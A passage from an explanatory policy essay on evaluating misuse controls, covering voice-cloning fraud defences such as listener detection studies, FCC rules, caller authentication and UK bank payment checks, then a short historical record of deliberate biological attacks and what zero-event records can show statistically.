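Investigators would probably still have identified Kramer if he had used an open model, because they traced the calls to him through the records of Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting. With an open model, Carpenter would have been harder to find if he had not told his story to NBC News, and no company could have suspended his access to a file on his own computer.

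### Listening for a fake

The person who answers the phone is often the last control before a fraud succeeds. The FBI advises people to listen closely to tone and word choice, but concedes that a cloned voice and a real one "can sound nearly identical".

Experiments suggest that listening is a poor defence against cloned voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid reported in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 that people who heard a real voice and its clone took them for the same person about 80% of the time. Listeners recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Lavan and colleagues, in a 2025 study in *PLOS One*, played 80 human and artificial voices to volunteers, who judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. A listener's belief that a voice was human was therefore only weak evidence that it was real.

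The volunteers heard strangers' voices, and parents may be better at recognising their own child. But the volunteers knew that some voices might be fake, could concentrate, and did not believe that a relative was in jail. A bad phone line also hides flaws in a clone. A useful study would test people on clones of their own relatives over a real telephone connection, with everyone's consent.

The bureau also advises people to find the supposed caller's number independently and ring back, or to agree on a secret word with their family. Neither method depends on hearing a difference, so both work equally well against a hosted service, an open model and a human mimic, and a criminal gains nothing by changing tools. Nobody appears to have measured how many people follow this advice or how much fraud it prevents.

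### Rules for telephone calls

On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the Biden calls, the FCC confirmed that existing restrictions on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. Companies and campaigns generally need the recipient's consent before making such calls. The ruling removed a possible excuse for robocallers and made it easier for state officials to bring cases against them. It matters less for scam calls aimed at one person, which were already illegal as fraud. According to Insurance Journal, the FCC was working on further AI rules when Donald Trump won the 2024 election, and it has since shown signs of loosening regulation.

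Caller authentication is meant to stop people from displaying false numbers. Under STIR/SHAKEN, the phone company that puts a call onto the network attaches a digital signature with one of three levels. The level shows how far the company has checked the caller's number, as the FCC (2024) explains in its settlement with Lingo. Other phone companies can use the signature to block or trace suspicious calls.

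The FCC found that Lingo gave Kramer's calls the highest level of caller authentication without trying to check the number. The signature was technically valid, so the system passed on a false assurance. Lingo's settlement, reported in WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024), gives phone companies a reason to be more careful. Caller authentication resembles a consent check because both depend on a company that earns money from the customer it is supposed to question. Caller authentication also does not cover voice messages sent on Signal.

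American regulators can also pursue impostors directly. Since the FTC finalised a rule against impersonating governments and businesses in 2024, it has brought a dozen cases and obtained more than $70 million for victims. That is about 2% of what people reported losing to impostors in 2025 alone. The cases the FTC describes involve sham tax services, insurance sellers and debt collectors, not cloned voices.

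### Checks on payments

Banks can intervene after a cloned voice has deceived a customer but before the money leaves the account. In Britain, a bank compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account and warns of a mismatch. This makes it harder for a criminal posing as a company's boss to get an urgent transfer sent to an account in somebody else's name. Staff in British branches also call the police when a customer seems to be paying a fraudster. According to UK Finance, they made 12,034 such calls in 2025, which led to 136 arrests and stopped customers from losing £58.8 million. That is roughly £4,900 per call, assuming no customers later sent the money another way.

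UK Finance thinks advertising and payment warnings probably explain the fall in scams by criminals posing as the police or a bank. The timing fits only loosely, because the largest banks introduced name checks during 2020 but losses to these scams rose from £90.9 million in 2020 to £137.3 million in 2021 before they began to fall. The pandemic may have masked an early effect, and the warnings have changed since. Without a group of similar banks that did not use the checks, nobody can say how much of the later fall the checks caused.

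The same data contain a pattern that looks like displacement, though from one fraud to another and not from one cloning tool to another:

| | Losses in 2020 | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim means to pay someone genuine, and the criminal diverts the money | £220m | £139m |
| Victim pays the intended person, who is a fraud | £201m | £437m |

Name checks and warnings work better against criminals posing as bank staff or bosses than against romance and investment scams. A victim who has spent months talking to a supposed investment adviser will expect to see the adviser's name on the account and will probably ignore a general warning. If criminals moved to romance and investment scams because the others had become harder, the checks worked where they applied, even though total losses rose.

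The series does not follow individual criminals, so this remains a guess. Investment scams have also grown in other countries. Some losses in the 2025 figures come from scams that began years earlier, because victims can take a long time to realise they have been cheated.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of such payments, and in the first year victims got back 88% of the losses the rule covers. The rule gives banks a strong reason to stop suspicious transfers. UK Finance argues that reimbursement does not stop fraud, since criminals keep the money, and wants technology and telephone companies to share the cost. Its members would benefit from that, but 17% of the cases in its sample, accounting for 28% of losses, did start with a call or text.

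YouTube's voice matching, which dates from September 2026, can help a singer or politician find videos that strangers have posted with clones of their voice, including clones made with open models. It does not cover private calls and voicemails, where most impersonation of relatives and bosses takes place.

### The few biological attacks on record

The record in biology is much shorter. Leaving aside state programmes, these are among the best-documented deliberate attacks with microbes:

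| Attack | Microbe and where it came from | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminate salad bars, Oregon, 1984 | *Salmonella* from a commercial medical supplier | 751 ill, none dead |
| The sect Aum Shinrikyo sprays anthrax from a roof, Tokyo, 1993 | A vaccine strain that is nearly harmless to people | None known |
| A laboratory worker poisons colleagues' pastries, Dallas, 1996 | *Shigella* from the hospital laboratory's own stock | 12 ill |
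| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | A virulent strain from US Army stocks, according to the FBI | 5 dead, 17 ill |

These attackers needed only access to the microbe and ordinary laboratory skills, not a paper of the kind that journals now review. The Oregon group ran a medical laboratory and could order bacteria like any other customer. The Dallas attacker worked near the freezer where the microbe was kept. These cases support controls on materials and staff more than controls on publication.

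Aum Shinrikyo is the most instructive case because it had money, scientists and a strong wish to kill. It tried to use anthrax and to make botulinum toxin, and failed at both. Genetic tests by Paul Keim, who later chaired the NSABB, and his colleagues matched the sect's anthrax to the vaccine strain. The group could presumably have read anything in a university library, but it still chose the wrong strain and made mistakes in the practical work. It turned to the nerve agent sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. This is also displacement, because the group responded to failure with one weapon by switching to another that it could make.

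The list may be incomplete, because a small attack can look like ordinary food poisoning, as the Oregon outbreak did at first, and governments keep some foiled plots secret. Aum's experience might also be less relevant to a group with better instructions, and people who worry about dual-use papers fear that kind of group.

### What zero attacks can show

Journal editors issued their statement on security in February 2003. No known attack before or since has drawn on dual-use research, so publication review had no recorded misuse to reduce.

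These records rule out very little. If attacks occur at random, n years without one exclude only rates above about 3/n per year at the usual 95% level (because e^(−3) is about 5%). The limit is about one attack every eight years for the nearly 24 years since the editors' statement, and about one every six years for the 19 years from the Oregon attack to the statement. Both records would probably look the same whether publication review had cut the true rate by nine-tenths or not at all.

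Another 24 years without an attack would lower the limit only to one attack every 16 years, which would still be a terrible rate for an attack that might start a pandemic.

Voice fraud produces enough cases to detect a control's effect within a year or two. Suppose investigators trace 360 cloned-voice complaints in one year to a single hosted service. The service then introduces a live consent check, and the next year they trace 270 complaints to it. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 25 (the square root of 360 + 270), so a drop of 90 would be hard to dismiss as luck.

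If the number of other complaints rose from 240 to 330, criminals had probably switched tools and the check had moved the fraud without reducing it. If the number stayed near 240, total misuse had fallen. A rise to 285 would suggest that about half of the blocked frauds had moved. Researchers would still need a comparison group.

Collecting such data would cost less than most of the controls it would help evaluate. The FBI could ask people who report a suspected clone whether they have a recording, and cloning companies could check those recordings against their logs and watermarks. Voicemails would be the easiest place to start because they are already recorded. Recordings made with open models would often match nothing, but a steady rise in unmatched recordings after a large service tightened its rules would be the first direct sign of displacement in voice cloning.
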